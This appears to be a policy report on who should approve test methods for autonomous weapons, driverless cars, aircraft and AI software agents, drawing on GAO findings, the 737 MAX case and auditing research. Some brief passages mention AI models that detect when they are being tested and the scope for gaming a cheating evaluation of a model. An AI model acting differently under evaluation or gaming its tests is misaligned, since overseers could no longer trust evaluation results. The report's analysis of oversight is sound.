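The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, so the shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. (These posts include administrators, and the figures leave out military staff.)

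GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes still on the list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or ones in fields they did not know well. The staff thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

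The 92 programmes that left the list may matter more than those that stayed, because DOT&E no longer approves their operational test plans unless they are major programmes. They must still test their weapons. Several factors led DOT&E to shorten the list, and GAO's published totals don't show how many of the 92 involve autonomous weapons.

Staff also told GAO they were worried that the armed services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing and buying weapons, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report a case of this happening, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes that use this route.

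### Ten military AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a second report, on whether the department follows its own principles for responsible AI. For approval, Directive 3000.09 requires the senior reviewers to check that weapons with AI comply with these principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI projects across the department as of February 2026, including some for automatic target recognition.

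GAO surveyed officials from ten projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of these answers.

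Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. The answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because an approval loses its value if nobody notices when the conditions it was based on change.

The office responsible for these principles is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

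### Type approval for driverless cars

In many countries, a public authority must examine and approve a car's design before the car can be sold, a process called type approval. In June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules adopted a regulation extending type approval to automated driving.

The regulation combines four kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must pass an audit of its safety management, which covers how it finds hazards and controls changes. It must also submit a safety case and credible test results, and monitor its cars in service. For the crossing with the parked van, an authority could ask how the developer compared its simulator with the track, then have some of the scenes repeated. The audit matters most after approval, since the authority cannot examine every later update itself.

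Under the UN agreement of 1958, a country that applies a regulation accepts approvals granted by other countries that apply it. Each country's traffic law still determines whether a car may drive itself on its roads. If a country finds that cars differ from the approved type, it informs the authority that approved them, which must get the fault corrected. New regulations take effect only after a notice period of at least six months, so nobody could have approved a car under this one by early December 2026.

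### Great Britain's test

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a self-driving authorisation that is separate from type approval. The transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

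Ministers must set out in a statement of safety principles what is acceptable, and the government has so far issued this statement only in draft. By law, the principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than without them. The careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. It would also count against a car that passed the parked van at 50 km/h because its sensors had not yet detected anyone.

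Each authorised car must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

### California's permits

California approves the operation of driverless cars, while the federal government regulates their design. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

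Rules from 2026 bring safety cases into this process. The department's 2025 draft also proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each permit stage for ordinary cars. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the usual formula gives 95% confidence only that the failure happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. Such a minimum can expose a car that fails often, but it provides almost no evidence about injuries or deaths, so the decision depends on the rest of the safety case.

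The department can suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can also send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

### Federal self-certification and the Zoox exemption

The US federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, can check this afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no general driving test for automated software. A company can therefore fit its software to a conventional car that meets the standards without asking NHTSA to approve the software or how it was tested.

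A car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, in July 2026. The exemption came with staged operational authorisations, so Zoox cannot move straight to unrestricted service.

This departs significantly from self-certification, because a federal agency decides in advance whether a driverless service may expand. But this federal review depends on the car's physical design. A company that uses similar software in a car with a steering wheel needs no exemption and doesn't have to go through these stages.

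### How aviation authorities accept a test method

Aviation regulators separate the safety requirement from the method of showing that an aircraft meets it, which is called a means of compliance. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Both authorities accept the software standard DO-178C as one means of compliance, and an applicant may propose another.

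The authority has to accept a new method before the applicant can rely on it. If existing rules do not cover a new technology, the authority can write special conditions for that aircraft. It then issues a type certificate for the finished design. Both authorities let approved manufacturers do some of the checking themselves. If a danger appears later, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive that requires repairs or grounds the fleet.

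Neural networks fit badly into this system because code coverage reveals little about them. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers software that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and that finishes learning before it enters service. It does not cover systems that act more independently or software that learns in flight. EASA proposed more formal rules in November 2025.

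The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so following it does not lead to certification. An applicant with a neural network must still agree on a method with the authority case by case.

### Software agents

Developers can release a general-purpose software agent in the United States without approval from any US authority. The developer chooses most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough and when to stop, as OpenAI did when it paused a training run in August 2026. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models, but they depend on the developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release.

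The EU has stronger powers, but it does not approve models in advance either. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

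A developer can still release a model first and argue with the Commission later. The Commission can run its own evaluations, which is valuable because it doesn't have to accept the developer's choice of tests. Its evaluators will face the same difficulties as other evaluators, including models that detect when they are being tested.

Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers. An audit can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly, but it cannot make a weak test informative. For example, Apollo Research's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra might have passed an audit of its procedures, even though Apollo put little weight on the results.

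On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

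### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who accepts the test method | Who approves the system | Main evidence | Who can stop it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons | DOT&E for major and listed programmes; otherwise mostly the armed services | Three senior officials, twice, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Test results, legal review, human control | Commanders and the secretary of defense |
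| UN type approval for cars | The national approval authority | The same authority | Safety audit, safety case, credible tests, monitoring in service | The approval authority |
| Great Britain | The approval authority and the transport secretary | The transport secretary | Ability to drive safely and legally, judged against the safety principles | The transport secretary |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, as part of its permit decision | The same department, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Safety case and test record | Either agency, for its own permits |
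| US federal rules for cars | Nobody in advance for driving software | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if the car needs an exemption | The manufacturer's own declaration | NHTSA, through recalls or the terms of an exemption |
| US and European aviation | The FAA or EASA | The same authority | An accepted means of compliance | The same authority |
| Software agents in the EU | The developer at first; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer | The developer's evaluations and risk assessment | The developer or the Commission |
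| Software agents in the US | The developer | The developer | The developer's tests, with audits under Illinois law or the voluntary accord | Mainly the developer |

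## Who should approve the methods of evaluation

An approval usually covers three decisions: whether the test method is fit to support the developer's claim, whether the results support that claim, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In several current regimes, one authority makes all three, although the decisions require different knowledge and affect different people.

### Three decisions behind one approval

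Suppose a developer claims that its car avoids a collision at least 95% of the time when someone steps out from behind a parked van.

| Decision | Question | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the method | Would these track runs expose a car that does worse than 95%? | Skill in testing, and no stake in the answer |
| Judging the results | Did the car avoid enough collisions, and which runs count? | The raw data, and no stake in the answer |
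| Accepting the remaining risk | Is a collision in up to 5% of these cases acceptable? | Authority to decide for the people at risk |

An official who accepts the remaining risk because the car "passed" has also accepted the method, perhaps without looking at it. If every run took place on a dry track, the official has accepted the risk on wet roads without knowing anything about it.

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reviews disputes between US weapons programmes and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, including disagreements over all three. DOT&E rejected the Navy's test plans for a destroyer's combat system because they left out an uncrewed test ship. Firing fast missiles at close range towards a crewed ship is too dangerous, so without one the Navy planned to rely on more limited firings and simulation. DOT&E said those firings would not produce enough data to check the simulation.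 Officials in two other programmes complained that DOT&E's reports obscured the fact that their systems had met their requirements. The Navy also wanted to deploy a new aircraft carrier before testing it against an underwater explosion, because the test could delay deployment by one to six months.

### The developer, and the Boeing 737 MAX

A developer that approves the methods for evaluating its own system will be well informed but may not be careful enough. It knows the system better than anyone and can test it earliest. It would also lose heavily if the system failed in public, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it gains from approval at once, while an accident may never happen, and other people would suffer most of the harm if one did.

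The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of delegated certification going wrong. Congress had required the FAA to run a programme delegating some certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees called authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a pilot's command, based on the reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in two crashes.

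The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reports in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

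Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten. The fault later occurred on three flights. Only one landed safely, and it had a third pilot in the cockpit who recognised the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

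The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but the inspector general also found that the FAA had misunderstood MCAS. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations allowed a poor method of showing that the aircraft was safe.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer newly selects to act on the agency's behalf. If a system can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must disclose how it works and how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates certain findings about critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers still do much of the routine checking.

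The case of one aircraft is evidence against letting a developer choose which of its assumptions to disclose to the approver. It is only weak evidence against all delegation, because aviation built its excellent safety record while manufacturers did some of the checking.

### The commander or operator

Commanders know what a mission requires, and their own troops suffer if a weapon fails or arrives too late. Few other people feel the effects of both. This is a good argument for letting commanders decide when the evidence is sufficient, but it assumes that the risk falls mainly on the people under their command.

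That assumption failed over El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon planned to test a laser for shooting down drug cartels' drones, while the FAA wanted to ensure that commercial flights would be safe (Fortune, 2026). The FAA closed the airspace for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. A US official told NPR that border officers, with the Pentagon's permission, had shot down a suspected drone that now appeared to be a party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the administration instead blamed the closure on a cartel drone.

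The laser may not have been autonomous, but an autonomous one would raise the same problem. The laser's users could judge the threat from drones, while airline passengers would have borne some of the risk. A commander deciding whether to fire at a drone has no time to consult an aviation authority, but there is time weeks earlier, when deciding where the laser may operate and what tests it must pass.

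Military users can also misjudge which tests are realistic. In one of GAO's cases, the Army proposed testing a self-propelled howitzer under conditions that DOT&E thought did not match how troops would probably use it.

### An independent government tester

A government test office does not sell the weapons it tests and has no deadline for fielding them. It also sees many programmes and can use secret information about enemy weapons. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because the armed services had been testing their own weapons too leniently. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) recounts an early case, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which misidentified the exhaust fans on a latrine as enemy aircraft and fired at them.

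GAO's figures give little support to the main objection, which is that testers demand too many tests because they get blamed for a bad weapon but not for a late one. DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes from 2010 to 2014, and the armed services, which had reason to complain, named 42 with significant disputes. GAO studied ten of the most serious and found DOT&E's concerns valid in all of them. Three of these disputes had large actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Over the same period, DOT&E approved 620 test plans and rejected 14.

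An earlier DOT&E study of 78 programmes put the average cost of operational testing at about 1% of a programme's total cost. This is the office's own figure, and averages hide expensive cases. Using the uncrewed ship to test the destroyer's combat system would have added an estimated $320 million to $470 million. The count of disputes also leaves out the time programmes spent reaching agreement, which some officials complained about. Over-testing may therefore be a bigger problem than GAO's figures show, but its critics have not measured it.

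An office inside the defence department is independent of the weapons programmes but not of the defence secretary, who can cut its staff. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Without those reports, outsiders have much less evidence to challenge a decision.

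### A regulator

A regulator has the strongest claim to accept risks on behalf of the public. It can act for people who neither make nor use the system, such as pedestrians. It can also compare evidence from several developers and withdraw an approval later.

A regulator is less well equipped to judge a new test method, since it often depends on the developer for information and expertise. Requiring developers to disclose their assumptions and giving the regulator access to outside experts would reduce this weakness. Excessive caution is harder to correct, because people blame regulators for accidents but rarely for deaths that a delayed car might have prevented. Elected politicians can help by setting the acceptable risk in advance, as Britain intends to do with its standard of a careful and competent driver. The regulator then only has to decide whether the evidence shows that a car meets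 that standard.

### Accredited assessors and who pays them

Accredited private assessors can provide expertise that a regulator lacks. But the developer usually chooses and pays them, so an assessor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract.

A randomised trial in India measured the effect of such a conflict of interest. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits. In the scheme that the researchers studied, most plants hired private firms to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules required qualified staff, recertification every two years and a new auditor after three years. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

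Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants in each of two regions, they changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
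- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, a step called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system lowered this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest auditors.

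Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together and could not separate their effects experimentally. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The trial still shows that accreditation and rotation are not enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

Back-checks would work well for some tests of autonomous systems. Suppose an assessor reports on 200 track runs and falsely records 20 collisions as safe passes. If a second team repeats 40 runs chosen at random, there is about a 99% chance that they include at least one of the false records. If only one record were false, the second team would miss it 80% of the time. These figures assume that the car behaves the same way in each repeat. The developer would also have to keep the tested software version available.

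Pollution audits are a poorer guide to accepting a test method. An engineer can measure a plant's waste water again, but no repeat measurement can show whether a simulator is credible enough. Assessors may also accept a weak safety case because they find the developer's reasoning convincing, and a fixed fee would not prevent that. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable assessors, and few firms can assess a driverless car.

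### Dividing the decisions

These arguments favour giving the decisions to different people. A reasonable division might be as follows.

| Decision | Driverless car | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the method | Developer | Developer and future users |
| Accepting the method | Regulator, with outside experts | Independent test office |
| Judging the results | Assessor assigned and paid by the regulator | Independent test office |
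| Accepting the remaining risk | Regulator, under a standard set by elected politicians | Commanders for their own troops, and civilian authorities for the public |

For a software agent, a public institute could accept the test method and assign an assessor, but it would need access to the model before release and enough time to use it.

Dividing the decisions among several approvers can lead to more meetings, repeated work and delay, and nobody may feel responsible for the final result. Each decision therefore needs one named approver and a deadline.

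### The argument from speed

In his memo ordering the cuts at DOT&E, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for hindering the rapid delivery of weapons and claimed savings of more than $300 million a year. He cited an internal review but gave no figure for how long DOT&E had delayed any weapon. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said the department had still not provided an analysis to justify the cut.

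Jones makes a better case for speed. He reports that developers describe long periods of uncertainty and late demands for tests nobody had mentioned at the start. He favours a 2025 Senate proposal, initially for software-intensive programmes, that would remove the need for DOT&E to approve test plans in advance. DOT&E would instead have continuous access to the raw data and assess whether they were sufficient. Jones accepts that GAO's findings support those who call the 2025 cut a false economy, and leaves open whether such a drastic reorganisation was the best approach.

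Hegseth's September 2026 counter-drone memo deals with delay more directly, though it covers only counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

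Counting the harm from delay is sensible. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would prevent one damaging attack every ten months. Three more months of testing would allow an average of 0.3 attacks. Suppose the gun also has a 10% chance of containing a fault that testing would find and that would otherwise cause one serious accident. Fielding the gun now would cause an average of 0.1 accidents. The commander should field it now if an attack and an accident are equally bad, but wait if the accident would bring down an airliner.

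The memo may bias this comparison towards approval, because ExecutiveGov describes a requirement to explain refusals but not approvals. Interim approvals are a useful compromise if they expire automatically and limit where troops may use the system. But they depend on earlier test results, so somebody still has to decide whether those tests were good enough.

### Whether late discovery costs more

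Supporters of thorough testing reply that skipping tests saves little time, because faults are harder to fix later. This is plausible for hardware. GAO notes that if testing reveals a fault after production has begun, the programme may have to delay production and modify the weapons it has already built. DOT&E made a similar point about the aircraft carrier. A shock test on the first ship could reveal weaknesses while later ships were still under construction, but postponing it to the second ship would have meant waiting another five to seven years.

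Neither example shows how much more it costs, on average, to find a fault late. DOT&E has also reported that operational tests continued to find significant problems that developmental tests had missed or could not have revealed. This is good evidence that late tests find faults, but DOT&E oversees those tests, and it does not give the cost of finding the faults late.

Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects in 2016 and found no consistent tendency for problems to take longer to fix when developers discovered them later. They measured the effort of fixing problems, not the harm the problems did before they were fixed. A fault in a driverless car can injure someone even if the company corrects it across its fleet overnight.

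Earlier testing could avoid much of the conflict between speed and safety. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a programme and test repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

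### Fixing the method before the results

If nobody approves the method until the results are in, the developer can choose a standard that its system already meets. Suppose the car at the hidden crossing has to avoid a collision in 95% of its track runs but does so in only 92 of 100. The developer then notices that the dummy's rail was wet in four of the eight failed runs and discards those four, which raises the score to 92 out of 96, or 95.8%. But the rail was also wet in 36 successful runs. Discarding all 40 wet runs would leave 56 successes out of 60, or 93.3%, and the car would still fail. A rule written beforehand about which runs count would have prevented the developer from discarding only the wet runs that failed.

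Anyone who was free to choose the scoring rule for cheating after METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol could have made the model look many times more capable.

Medical trials provide some evidence that fixing the method in advance changes what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Researchers then began to register their main measure of success in advance, and 2 of the 25 trials published later reported a significant benefit. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

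Testers still need freedom to investigate surprises. They can do so in exploratory tests without a pass mark, then settle the method for a new set of tests that will decide approval. If they have to change the approved method, they should record the reason before anyone sees the results.

### Designing to the test

Developers also learn from a fixed method what to optimise. In 2012, IIHS, the US insurers' research institute, introduced a crash test in which a small part of a car's front, on the driver's side, strikes a barrier. Manufacturers improved their cars, and seven small sport utility vehicles that the institute chose for a further test in 2016 all had a good rating on the driver's side. When it tested their passenger side, only one performed well enough for a good rating. Those cars had no autonomous software, but a driverless car could be just as specialised if its developer knew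 that the van in the test always stood 2 metres from the crossing.

The approver can publish the rules without revealing which scenes it will use. For the hidden crossing, it could announce the ranges of speeds and distances, the road conditions, the number of runs and the pass mark. Once the developer has submitted the software and can no longer change it, the approver would draw 200 of the 100,000 possible scenes at random.

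Random selection does not help if the approved ranges leave out something important, such as children who run. The approver should therefore review the ranges whenever crashes or exploratory tests reveal a new hazard. Developers may object that the standard keeps changing, so each revision needs a start date. The approver also has to decide whether cars already on the road must pass the new test.
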